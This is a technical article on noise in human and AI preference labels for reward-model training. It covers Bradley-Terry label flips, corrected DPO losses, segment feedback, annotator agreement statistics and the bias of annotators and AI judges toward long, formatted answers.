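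A weak correlation across the whole response is worse than a strong one within short blocks, because it limits what any length can achieve. If every pair of tokens in a response has a correlation ρ, the average score varies as much as an average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent tokens. For ρ = 0.05, this effective length is about 18 at 200 tokens and 19 at 500, and it never exceeds 20. The approximate probability of reversal then stays above 10% however long the responses are. A misunderstanding of the prompt could cause this kind of correlation, since it affects the quality of everything that follows.

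A version of the theorem can allow for such dependence by tracking how the expected final score changes as the text unfolds. These successive expectations form a martingale, which is a sequence whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its current value. The Azuma-Hoeffding inequality then gives

P(S_w ≤ S_l) ≤ exp(−2G² / Σ d_t²),

where S_w and S_l are now the summed scores of the winning and losing responses, and G is the expected gap between them. The sum runs over all the tokens of both responses, and d_t is the width of the interval within which token t can move the expected final gap, given all the tokens before it. The other conditions of the original theorem remain, but the tokens don't have to be independent.

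If no token affects the expected rewards of later ones, d_t equals c. Otherwise, d_t also includes the token's effect on those later rewards. Suppose the first token of each 200-token response determines whether all later tokens have expected rewards 0.1 above or 0.1 below their usual level. That token can then change the expected total by 2 + 199 × 0.2, or about 42, instead of 2. The bound rises from 0.14 to 0.53, and longer responses can't bring it below 0.37.

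The actual probability of reversal in this example is about 12.5%. In a quarter of pairs, the better response gets the bad opening and the worse response gets the good one, which cuts the per-token gap from 0.2 to zero. The remaining variation then reverses half of those pairs.

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) gives an example of such jumps. It tests whether a reward model's scores for unfinished responses behave like expectations of the final score. When the model scored the answer "It is Rome" to a question about the capital of Italy, the score fell at first, then rose sharply once "Rome" appeared. Adding a suffix to make "Rome, GA" lowered it again. In these short answers, a few tokens move the expected score much more than the others, so a single range c would describe the tokens poorly. The example doesn't provide the limits on d_t that the inequality needs.

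### The annotator's own randomness

Order reversal adds to the label flips that the Bradley-Terry model predicts, which are more likely when the two responses have similar rewards. Response length and reward range limit how rare those predicted flips can be.

If two responses have equal length n and the same limits on their token rewards, their summed scores can differ by at most nc. An annotator who follows the Bradley-Terry model on these sums therefore picks the worse response with probability at least

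1 / (1 + exp(nc)).

This lower bound on flips follows from the Bradley-Terry formula. With c = 2 and 50 tokens, it is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which is too small to be useful in practice. If annotators instead compare average scores, the gap can't exceed c, so the lower bound is 1/(1 + exp(c)), or about 12% for c = 2, at any length.

A wider token-reward range lowers this minimum but raises the upper bound on order reversal, because it allows both large gaps that annotators can easily see and large random swings.

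*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) points out that near-certain preferences are common in practice and imply a very large range of response scores under the Bradley-Terry model. Under this model, for 99% of annotators to prefer the same response, the two scores must differ by about 4.6. If a response's score is the sum of its token rewards, long responses can reach this gap with small token rewards. Over 200 tokens, a token-reward range of 0.023 is enough, whereas averaging the rewards requires a range of at least 4.6.

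In practice, the total gap varies from pair to pair. If it follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, a standard approximation for the probability that the annotator prefers the response expected to be worse is

σ(−μ / √(1 + πs²/8)).

With a mean gap of 1 and no spread, the probability that an annotator prefers the response expected to be worse is 0.27. A standard deviation of 2 raises this to about 0.35, because that response is actually better in some pairs, and annotators often notice.

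The same spread makes labels more accurate when they are judged against the two responses' actual scores. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, the label contradicts the actual order in about 20% of pairs, down from 27% with no spread, because more pairs have a large gap in one direction or the other. Spread therefore raises the error rate to 35% if the label should identify the better writer or model, but lowers it to about 20% if the label should identify the better of two particular texts.

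If responses get longer while the mean gap in total reward stays at 1, the gap's standard deviation keeps growing and labels become less reliable. When token rewards are independent, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, the gap's standard deviation is 5 at 50 tokens and 10 at 200. The probability of preferring the response expected to be worse is then 42% at 50 tokens and 46% at 200, which is close to chance.

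These calculations all assume that the annotator takes in the whole response. A test by Huang and colleagues shows what can happen when a judge doesn't. Their 8,000-token responses contained eight inserted errors and their 1,000-token responses contained one, so the longer pairs should have been easier to judge under summed scores and about equally hard under average scores. But GPT-4o's accuracy generally fell as the responses got longer, while the Skywork reward model's accuracy depended much less on length. Order reversal can't explain the decline, because one copy in each pair was built to be better. The GPT-4o version dates from August 2024, and newer models may handle long texts better. Human annotators may behave differently from either model, but a reader who misses part of a long answer can mislabel a pair even when the total gap is large.

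## What noisy whole-response labels cost in training data

When an annotator skims a long answer and picks the wrong response, the label is flipped, and a reward model trains on it like any other label. In the simplest theory, every label has the same probability ε of being flipped.

### Flips at a fixed rate

Let P be the probability that an annotator prefers response A under the Bradley-Terry model. The dataset records a preference for A if the annotator prefers A and no flip occurs, or if the annotator prefers B and a flip occurs. The recorded share is therefore P(1 − ε) + (1 − P)ε. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, show that DPO learns exactly this share if it reaches the minimum of its expected loss:

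learned probability = P + (1 − 2P)ε.

If one response is truly preferred with probability P = 0.8 and a random fraction ε = 0.25 of labels are flipped, the reward model learns a probability of 0.65, and the reward margin falls from 1.39 to 0.62. The flips multiply the probability's distance from one half by 1 − 2ε, which here reduces it from 0.30 to 0.15. The model therefore still ranks the two responses in the right order as long as ε is below one half.

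But this holds only for responses that annotators compared directly. Flips shrink large margins proportionally more than small ones, which can reorder responses that are linked only through comparisons with other responses. Suppose four responses W, X, Y and Z have true scores of 4, 3, 1.5 and 0. Annotators compare W with Z, X with Y, and Y with Z, and 10% of the labels flip. The margin between W and Z falls from 4 to 2.05. The margins between X and Y and between Y and Z fall from 1.5 to 1.12 each, which puts X 2.24 above Z. A reward model that fits all three comparisons ranks X above W, although 73% of annotators would prefer W. Many preference datasets have only one pair per prompt, so a reward model has to infer most rankings from what different responses have in common.

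Flipped labels should produce a higher loss than correct ones, but the difference can be small enough to make them difficult to find this way. Liang and colleagues show this with the DPO loss. If 60% of annotators prefer the better response and 30% of labels flip, the fully trained model gives that response a probability of only 0.54. A correct label then has a loss of 0.62 and a flipped one 0.78. Flipped labels are guaranteed to have the higher loss only if the model's probabilities are within 4 percentage points of their final values, which is hard to achieve partway through training.

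### The price in extra data

If the flip rate is known, a different loss can undo the shrinkage. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, take the usual loss L for the recorded label and the loss L′ for the opposite label, and combine them:

corrected loss = ((1 − ε)L − εL′) / (1 − 2ε).

The corrected loss, averaged over random flips, equals the ordinary loss on the unflipped label. For example, suppose ε = 0.4 and the annotator chose the higher-scoring response at a margin of 1. The ordinary loss is 0.31 for that choice and 1.31 for the opposite label. The corrected loss is −1.69 if the dataset records the choice correctly and 3.31 if the label flips. Their average, weighted 60 to 40, is 0.31, which matches the ordinary loss on the annotator's choice.

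But the correction makes the loss on each label noisier. The two corrected losses differ by 5, while the two ordinary losses differ by 1. This factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the flip rate, also appears in the bound that Chowdhury and colleagues prove for the error in the trained model's parameters. It is 1.25 at a flip rate of 10%, 2 at 25% and 5 at 40%. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so offsetting the flips takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data, or about 1.6, 4 and 25 times as much at those three rates.

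The same loss works for training a separate reward model. The researchers tried this with pairs of film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward and flipping 40% of the labels. They then used each reward model to train GPT-2 Large to write positive reviews. The reviews had an average true reward of 0.78 with the ordinary loss and 0.94 with the corrected one, compared with 0.99 without flipped labels.

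The theory assumes the developer knows the flip rate, but in practice Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning it by cross-validation. Guessing too low leaves some of the shrinkage in place, and guessing too high can be worse. If the true rate is 10% and the loss is set for 20%, the correction overshoots on every pair where more than 87.5% of annotators prefer the same response. No finite margin minimises the corrected loss on such pairs, so training keeps pushing their scores apart.

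Flips do less damage if only the order of the responses matters. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, bound how often a trained model ranks a new pair wrongly. They assume that prompts fall into two clusters and that the preferred response is a single token, different for each cluster. If the clusters are tight and far apart, the error rate stays near zero until the flip rate ε is close to one half, and the remaining gap shrinks roughly like √(log N / N) as the number of pairs N grows. If the clusters are loose, the number of pairs needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², the same factor as before.

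Im and Li tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B to recognise statements that express a particular trait. The model represented positive and negative statements very differently for one trait and more similarly for another. It stayed accurate at higher flip rates on the first trait than on the second. The theory doesn't cover response length, because every response in it is a single token.

This guarantee is compatible with the much larger effect of label noise in the bound by Chowdhury and colleagues. A model can rank nearly every pair correctly while its margins are far too small, and a count of ranking errors ignores the margins. Reinforcement learning uses the scores themselves, so a reward model that ranks accurately may still give it a distorted measure of how much better one response is than another.

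### Flips that depend on the pair

Im and Li expect their theorem to hold when each pair has its own flip rate, with the average rate in place of ε. That seems right only if the rates don't depend on the content. Suppose 60% of labels flip in one of their two clusters and none flip in the other. The average rate is 30%, well below one half, but a model that learns the majority label in each cluster will misjudge about half of all new pairs.

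The shift formula multiplies the distance of a pair's preference probability from one half by 1 − 2ε_x, where ε_x is that pair's flip rate. If ε_x exceeds one half, this factor is negative, so the recorded majority favours the worse response. Collecting more labels of the same kind then only makes the model more confident in the wrong order.

If the rate of flipped labels varies from pair to pair, a reward model can learn the wrong order even when every rate is below one half. Suppose X is truly 2 points better than Z, and Y is 1 point better than Z. If 30% of the labels flip when annotators compare X with Z, perhaps because X is long and hard to check, the learned margin between them is only 0.63. If no labels flip for Y and Z, their margin stays at 1, and the model ranks Y above X.

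Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, propose a training method for such noise called FA-DPO, short for Flipping-Aware Direct Preference Optimization. If p is the model's probability for the recorded label before any flip, the loss is

−log((1 − ε_x)p + ε_x(1 − p)).

A second, much smaller model estimates ε_x, the probability that a pair's label is wrong. When the estimate is above one half, training favours the response that the dataset marks as rejected. When it is exactly one half, the pair has no effect on training.

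The flip model calculates ε_x from the average length of the two responses and the absolute difference between their lengths, along with similar features based on the probabilities and scores the language model assigns to the texts. Xu and colleagues include length because longer responses take more effort to read, which may lead to more mistakes.

But an absolute difference in length does not show which response is longer, so the flip model cannot represent length bias directly. Annotators who favour long answers will make more mistakes when the better answer is the shorter one. FA-DPO would use the same length features whether the good answer had 300 tokens and the bad one 600, or the reverse. It can capture fatigue, but the measured length bias covered in the next section calls for a flip rate that depends on whether the better answer is the longer one.

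Xu and colleagues tested the method on label flips they generated themselves. They calculated a flip rate for each pair from the features above and reversed the label if the rate exceeded 0.8. The table shows how often Pythia-1B, a small language model, correctly ranked unaltered test pairs from UltraFeedback after training.

| Training method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
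| DPO | 68.2% | 58.6% | 51.9% |
| Corrected loss with one fixed flip rate | 70.1% | 61.7% | 47.7% |
| FA-DPO | 73.1% | 69.8% | 70.8% |

FA-DPO's accuracy hardly fell, but the test suited the method. The flip rates it learned correlated at 0.95 with average response length, so it could recover many labels by learning to reverse those of long pairs. Flips by real annotators may not follow such a simple rule. Without added flips, FA-DPO was more accurate than DPO but did not generate better text. An AI judge preferred each method's responses to the starting model's about 67% of the time.

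Preferences and flip rates are also hard to learn from the same labels. If 65% of the labels for a pair favour A, the true preference could be 80% with a flip rate of 25%, or 65% with no flips. Xu and colleagues prove that the loss recovers the right preferences if the flip rates are correct, and that the flip rates converge quickly if the preferences are correct. Neither proof covers training that starts with both unknown. Independent evidence about errors, such as repeated labels or checks on annotators, would help separate true preferences from flips.

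### Clean labels and informative labels

Labels on pairs with a large gap are less noisy, but they give less information about the size of the gap. The preference probability is a logistic function of the gap, and its slope, σ(1 − σ), shrinks as the gap grows. Widening a gap from 0 to 0.5 raises the probability from 50% to 62%, but widening it from 5 to 5.5 raises it only from 99.3% to 99.6%, which takes a great many labels to detect.

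The next table gives the number of labels needed to estimate a gap to a fixed precision, relative to the number needed when the gap is zero and no flips are added. These numbers are calculated from the Bradley-Terry model, assuming many independent labels per pair and a known flip rate.

| True gap | Labels that favour the better response | Slope | Relative number of labels | With 10% random flips |
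|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% (a tie) | 0.25 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.10 | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 38 | 830 |

At a gap of 5, one label is almost enough to tell which response is better, but measuring the gap takes 38 times as many labels as it does near zero. Random flips make this difference much larger, because the estimate depends on the share of annotators who prefer the worse response, which is only 0.7% at this gap. If 10% of labels also flip at random, the flips far outnumber the real preferences for the worse response. The factor of 1.6 from the previous calculation is therefore accurate for close pairs but far too low for measuring wide gaps.

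This slope also appears in Chowdhury and colleagues' error bound for a fixed dataset. The bound is divided by the smallest slope in the allowed range of margins, so raising the largest possible margin from 2 to 5 makes the bound about 16 times larger. A wide range of rewards can therefore make training harder even without order reversals or careless mistakes by annotators. The bound is pessimistic because it treats every pair as if it had the widest possible margin.

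### One label per segment

Labelling each segment of a long response separately keeps the scores behind the labels closer to zero, where the logistic curve is steeper. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) analyse this idea in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* for an agent that learns by trial and error. Each attempt has H steps, divided into m segments of equal length, and each step earns a reward between −r_max and r_max. After each segment, the agent receives a thumbs-up with probability σ(total reward of the segment) and a thumbs-down otherwise.

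The researchers measure regret, which is the total reward that the agent loses over all its attempts compared with the best possible behaviour. Their upper bound on regret contains the factor

exp(H·r_max / (2m)).

If H·r_max = 10, this factor is 148 with one label for the whole attempt, 2.7 with five segments and 1.6 with ten. Du and colleagues also prove that every algorithm faces nearly the same exponential growth on the hardest problems. In their simulations, with 100 steps and r_max = 0.5, regret rose steeply as the number of segments fell from 20 to 1.

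The factor comes directly from the logistic slope. A segment's total reward can be as large as x = H·r_max/m, and at that value

1 / √slope = e^(x/2) + e^(−x/2),

which is almost exactly e^(x/2) when x is large. Estimation error is proportional to 1/√slope for a given number of labels, so flatter parts of the curve lead to larger errors and more regret.

Adding segments helps only up to a point, because the lower bound in the paper contains a factor of √m as well as the exponential. With H·r_max = 10, the product of the two factors is about 148 for one segment, 6.1 for five, 5.2 for ten and 10.5 for a hundred. Hidden constants make the absolute values meaningless, but the pattern makes sense because a very short segment has a total reward near zero, so its label is close to a coin toss.

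If the agent sees each segment's total reward as a number with some random noise, the best achievable regret doesn't depend on the number of segments, m, apart from logarithmic factors. For example, if each of 100 steps adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the noise in the overall total has a standard deviation of 10, whether the agent sees one total or adds up ten subtotals. The exponential penalty therefore comes from turning a score into a yes-or-no answer, not from judging the whole attempt at once.

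*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends these results to problems with too many situations to list separately, assuming that each step's reward is a weighted sum of known features. The exponential factor for yes-or-no labels remains, and the lower bound now fully matches it. The number of segments still makes little difference when the labels are numerical totals.

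They also let the algorithm choose where to divide each attempt, but their bound is lowest when all segments have the same length. The longest segment dominates the bound because its slope can be the flattest. For example, if two equal segments can each have a total reward of up to 5, changing those limits to 8 and 2 makes the slope-dependent part of the bound about three times larger. The calculation assumes that every step might earn the maximum reward. The result is only an upper bound, so it doesn't show that dividing a text at meaningful places is useless.

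Reward models usually learn from comparisons, which avoid some of this exponential growth in the number of labels needed. In the hardest case that Du and colleagues construct, the best behaviour earns r_max at every step and the alternatives earn slightly less. If two attempts have total rewards of 10 and 9.9, their chances of a thumbs-up differ by about five in a million. In a direct comparison, the better one wins 52.5% of the time, so detecting the difference takes far fewer labels. A comparison depends on the gap between the two scores, so it can be informative even when two long answers both score very high. The curve flattens only when the scores are far apart.

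The agent in these papers can also choose its next attempt based on what it has learned, whereas a reward model learns only from the pairs already in its dataset, which may contain few examples of the responses that matter most. Regret also differs from a reward model's accuracy, so a factor of 148 in a regret bound doesn't mean that a reward model needs 148 times as many labels or makes 148 times as many mistakes.

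### When one label per response is enough

Some theory for fixed datasets is more favourable to whole-response labels. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) challenges the view that learning from judgements of whole outcomes is inherently harder than learning from judgements of each step. Its analysis includes Bradley-Terry comparisons of whole sequences of steps, which it converts into data with a reward for each step.

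*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) summarises the conditions behind this result. The data must cover the relevant behaviour well, and the class of models must be able to represent the true rewards or values. Labels on whole outcomes then do as well as labels on steps, up to factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps, H. This is much better than exponential growth, but long responses can still require far more data. For example, a factor of H² would be 250,000 for a response of 500 tokens.

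The amount of data needed also depends on how the steps combine. The 2026 paper shows that learning from whole outcomes can require exponentially more data if an outcome counts as a success only when every step succeeds, even if the data cover each individual step well. For example, if each of 20 steps independently succeeds half the time, only about one attempt in a million succeeds completely. Nearly every label is then "failure", whichever steps went wrong, so the labels provide little information.

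*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared labeling each step of a solution with labeling the solution as a whole, using mathematics problems. The researchers trained reward models on the same solutions, between 1 and 200 per problem, with labels from a larger reward model. Step labels gave significantly better results at every dataset size. Whole-solution labels from the larger model worked better than checking only the final answer, which can be right even when the reasoning is wrong.

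According to the 2026 paper, the favourable theory suggests that such experimental gaps may come from the training algorithms rather than from a lack of information in the labels. Mathematics is a poor test of that explanation because one wrong step can invalidate a whole solution, which is closer to the exponential case than to a sum of rewards. Step labels also provide many more judgements per solution. The experiment therefore doesn't show how large the advantage of step labels would be for an essay or a summary, where one weak sentence usually doesn't ruin the rest.

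## How often annotators disagree, and how length sways them

A developer needs a value for the flip rate ε to correct for flipped labels, or to work out how much extra data would make up for them. Published estimates for real datasets range from about 1% to almost 50%, largely because researchers counted different things as noise.

### Estimated noise rates by dataset

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), Pan, Yang and colleagues estimated the share of wrong labels in five public datasets:

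| Dataset | Who labelled it | Labels checked | Flagged as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's dialogues) | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP (online forum posts) | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

The researchers got these figures by running Cleanlab, an open-source library that looks for labels that contradict a classifier's predictions, not by having people recheck the labels. Its standard method trains a classifier on part of the data and predicts the labels of the rest, so that no label influences its own prediction. It then calculates how confident the classifier usually is about each kind of label, and flags an example if the classifier predicts a different label with at least the usual confidence for that label. The noise rate is the share of labels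 that are flagged.

At least three of the five rates seem to describe labels on single responses rather than comparisons. In their experiments, Pan and colleagues split the scores for single responses in HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF at the median into "high" and "low". If they gave Cleanlab the same labels, a flagged HelpSteer label means that a response's helpfulness score seems to be on the wrong side of the median.

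HH-RLHF contains only comparisons, about 161,000 in its training set. The table's 321,600 is twice that number, so the researchers probably labelled each response separately as chosen or rejected. This would produce a high noise rate even if every comparison were correct, because a good response counts as rejected whenever its partner is better. If the two responses in each pair are random draws from the same range of quality, and the better one always wins, a judge who knows exactly how good a response is but never sees its partner will still guess wrong 25% of the time. The 39% is therefore not the share of pairs with flipped labels.

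The 47.8% for SHP may also be due more to a weak classifier than to careless people, because a classifier that had learned nothing would disagree with about half of the labels.

Low rates, by contrast, can understate the errors. If an AI annotator consistently overrates long answers, a classifier trained on its scores will learn to overrate them too, so Cleanlab will flag few of the resulting errors. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4, which labelled UltraFeedback, is 86.0% accurate on RewardBench, a collection of pairs with a known better response. That 14% error rate is for different pairs, so it doesn't contradict the 6.1% in the table, but it gives some reason to doubt that Cleanlab catches most of GPT-4's mistakes.

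*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) avoids the problem with single responses by checking whole pairs. An independent reward model scored both responses in each pair and, in a "non-negligible number" of cases, gave the rejected one the higher score. But this method counts the reward model's own mistakes as label errors.

An older table in the 2024 paper by Gao and colleagues compares labels with reference labels, such as those of domain experts. Crowdworkers disagreed with the reference labels on 19–37% of pairs from MT-Bench, a set of test conversations. AI judges disagreed with them on 15–34% of MT-Bench pairs, 22% of Reddit summaries and about 28–30% of Anthropic's dialogues. Reward models disagreed with them 21–37% of the time.

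References contain errors too. If an annotator and the reference are each independently wrong on 10% of pairs, they disagree on 18%, and this method would count all 18% as the annotator's noise.

### Converting agreement into a flip rate

If two people label the same pair, their agreement gives an estimate of the flip rate without any reference. Suppose each of them picks the wrong response with probability ε, independently of the other. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate A is

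A = (1 − ε)² + ε².

Solving for ε gives

ε = (1 − √(2A − 1)) / 2.

| Agreement | Implied flip rate | Extra data needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 1.25 times |
| 80% | 11% | 1.7 times |
| 73% | 16% | 2.2 times |
| 68% | 20% | 2.8 times |
| 60% | 28% | 5 times |
| 55% | 34% | 10 times |

The last column is the factor 1/(1 − 2ε)² from the previous section, which simplifies to 1/(2A − 1).

The formula treats all disagreement as random flipping, including the disagreement that the Bradley-Terry model predicts for close pairs. Two annotators who follow that model on a pair with a score gap of 1 agree 61% of the time, which the formula converts to a flip rate of 27%. If a developer used that rate in the corrected loss, training would push the two scores apart without limit, because the better response wins 73% of the labels, just as it would if everyone preferred it and 27% of labels were flipped.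 Developers therefore can't base the correction on an agreement rate unless they can separate random flips from ordinary disagreement about close pairs.

The formula also assumes that every pair is equally hard. If annotators never err on half of the pairs and err 40% of the time on the other half, they agree on 76% of pairs overall. The formula would then give a flip rate of 14%, but the true average is 20%.

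Differences between annotators do less harm. If researchers match annotators at random, the formula gives their average error rate, though it can't show who makes the errors. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates a separate reliability for each of the 227 annotators of MultiPref, a dataset with four labels per pair. Most of the estimates were high, but a sizeable minority were much lower. Training that gave the less reliable annotators less weight produced better language models than ordinary DPO. However, either carelessness or unusual tastes can lower an annotator's estimated reliability.

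Agreement rates don't reveal errors that annotators share. Suppose every annotator mislabels the same 20% of pairs because of a misleading feature, and each makes independent errors on 10% of the rest. Two annotators would agree on about 86% of pairs, which would imply a flip rate of about 8% if all errors were independent, but 28% of their labels would be wrong.

Real differences of taste have the opposite effect. If people split evenly on 40% of pairs because they want different things, and agree on the rest, overall agreement is 80%. The formula then gives a flip rate of 11%, even though nobody made a mistake.

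### Datasets with several labels per pair

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues found that annotators were divided on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They counted a pair as divided if its annotators preferred different responses, leaving out pairs with only ties or slight preferences. MultiPref has 10,461 pairs, each labelled by two crowdworkers and two experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field, according to *ResponseRank* (2025). In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each response separately.

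These percentages depend on the number of annotators. With a flip rate of 12%, two annotators disagree on 21% of pairs, but four annotators are split on 40%. A dataset can therefore look more divided just because it has more labels per pair.

The researchers also looked for the causes of disagreement in samples from both datasets. A single disagreement could have several causes:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
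|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

One prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response discussed six factors in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. It's hard to call a preference for either response a mistake. Errors in a response contributed to only a minority of disagreements, so most of the 39% and 24% can't simply count as label flips. But identifying the causes of disagreement also takes judgement, and the researchers agreed only moderately when they classified the same examples.

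Filtering can make agreement look much higher. Researchers often report Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Zhang and colleagues used a version that gives large disagreements more weight and found 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues report 0.890 on the same measure for HelpSteer3-Preference, which has over 40,000 pairs and three to five annotators per pair. But before calculating it, they kept only the three labels for each pair that agreed most, then dropped pairs where even those three were far apart. If five annotators chose between two responses by coin toss, at least three would always match, so keeping the three closest labels would turn random choices into perfect agreement.

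Strict recruitment may explain part of the high κ for HelpSteer3-Preference. Annotators in the science subset needed a relevant degree, for example, and those in the code subset needed experience as software engineers. The published κ isn't enough to determine how much of the agreement comes from better annotators and how much from filtering, or how reliable a single unfiltered label would be.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM to train reward models on the share of annotators who prefer each response. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in five countries. At least ten people labelled each of 2,582 prompts, enough to distinguish a nine-to-one vote from an even split. The researchers generated the responses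 to express different values, so people would probably disagree more on these prompts than on ordinary requests.

Asking the same person twice removes differences in taste between people as a source of disagreement. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time, which the formula converts to a flip rate of 20%. When their original preference was slight, they made the same choice in only 17 of 29 cases (59%). The researchers then tested their models only on pairs with a strong preference.

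This is fairly direct evidence that individual labels are unstable, but with only 75 comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 79%. Annotators could also answer "about the same", so some of the changes may have been from a slight preference to a tie rather than to the other response.

### Agreement on long and short responses

In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) asked five experts to rank long research reports that AI systems had written in answer to computer-science questions. Each expert read three reports at a time, which took 45 to 50 minutes, and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Two experts judged each set, and they agreed on 55.0% of the resulting pairs of reports.

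The conversion formula would turn 55% agreement into a flip rate of 34%, but it assumes only two possible answers. Here, experts could also declare a tie, and a tie and a slight preference counted as a disagreement. The researchers write that agreement rises to 82.9% if such cases get half credit. That can't be quite right, because half credit for all the remaining 45% would bring the total to only 77.5%. Full credit for cases with one tie would fit the figure, and would mean that the experts preferred opposite reports in about 17% of pairs.

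Other studies of long reports, which Hwang and colleagues list for comparison, found agreement of 68%, 68.4% and 84%. Experts agreed on 55% of reports in one study and 84% in another, though all the reports were long, so length can hardly explain the difference. A better explanation, which the researchers offer, is that experts agree less when the systems are close in quality. When they compared only three systems of clearly different quality, agreement rose substantially. The experts also valued different things. One expert's rankings most closely followed their ratings of relevance and coverage, while another gave more weight to whether citations supported the claims.

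A few studies report agreement separately for shorter and longer texts, but their results conflict. In *The Next Chapter* (2023), crowdworkers rated stories for qualities such as coherence and fluency. They agreed most on the shortest stories, which had five sentences, and least on those with more than 20. The short and long stories came from different datasets, so they differed in kind as well as length.

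*DeepRepoQA* (2026) compares human and AI scores for answers to questions about software code. The correlation between them was 0.98 for answers of up to 300 words and 0.92 for longer ones. These correlations don't measure whether people agree with each other.

HelpSteer3-Preference shows the reverse pattern. Its code subset has the longest responses (2,101 characters on average) and the highest κ (0.897), while its multilingual subset has the shortest responses (1,157 characters) and the lowest κ (0.857). But a different company supplied the multilingual annotators, who more often gave cautious answers such as "slightly better". Character counts are also hard to compare between languages, since Chinese and Korean need fewer characters for the same content.

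None of these studies held the quality gap constant, so they don't isolate the effect of length. Correlations and κ also depend on how much quality varies between responses. Suppose two raters score responses with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 1. Their scores correlate at 0.90 if true quality has a standard deviation of 3, but at 0.80 if it has a standard deviation of 2, even though the raters are just as careful. Raters could therefore agree less on long answers simply because those answers are more alike in quality.

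A better test would start with pairs of responses that differ in one known way, add varying amounts of the same text to both, and ask people to compare them at each length. The experiment by Huang and colleagues described earlier came close, but its judges were AI models, and the number of inserted errors increased with length.

### Longer responses win more often

Agreement can't reveal a preference that most annotators share, and the best-documented one is for longer responses. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, compared the average lengths, in words, of preferred and rejected responses:

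| Dataset | Who labelled it | Preferred | Rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Arena | People | 192 | 160 | 20% |
| Mixture of public datasets | People and AI | 167 | 140 | 19% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 325 | 239 | 36% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 198 | 175 | 13% |

The researchers conclude that GPT-4 usually favours length more strongly than people do. However, the datasets contain different responses, and the smallest difference also comes from GPT-4. The researchers suggest that UltraFeedback has a smaller difference because GPT-4 first rated specific qualities, such as honesty and truthfulness, instead of giving one overall judgement.

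*PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of responses in several languages, found that people favoured longer responses slightly more than AI judges did. The preference grew with the difference in length. AI judges chose the longer response about 60% of the time when it was 40 to 100 words longer. Beyond that, the preference weakened, perhaps because very long responses in these languages sometimes contained gibberish.

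If longer and shorter responses were equally good on average, a 60% win rate for the longer one would correspond to a bonus of log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 points under the Bradley-Terry model. With a true quality gap of 1 point, annotators would then choose the worse response 20% of the time when the better one is longer and 36% of the time when it is shorter. Without the bonus, the error rate would be 27% in both cases. If the better response is equally likely to be longer or shorter, the average error rate rises only to 28%, so it barely reflects the bias, even though most of the errors now favour the longer response.

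### Separating padding from content

A longer response may win because it contains more useful information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) therefore divides quality into "desirability", which covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as consistency and lack of toxicity, and "information mass", the amount of information in a response. The paper also tests responses padded by copying and pasting their own text, which adds length but no information. These responses won significantly more often when Llama3-8B was the judge than when larger models were, which is good evidence of length bias in a weak AI judge.

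*DeepRepoQA* checks AI judges for length bias by comparing their scores with human scores. On average, the AI judges gave lower scores than people did to short, medium and long answers alike. The gap tended to be slightly smaller for longer answers, but length explained only about 3% of its variation. This comparison can't detect a length bias that AI judges and people share equally, because it raises both sets of scores by the same amount.

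Long answers have more room for lists and headings, so some of the apparent preference for length may be a preference for formatting. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues removed a particular format from responses and asked AI judges to compare the two versions, using 200 pairs for each format. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with a list 75.75% of the time. This shows a strong format bias in AI judges, but not how much of the human preference for long answers comes from formatting, because they didn't run the same kind of test for length or ask people to judge these pairs.

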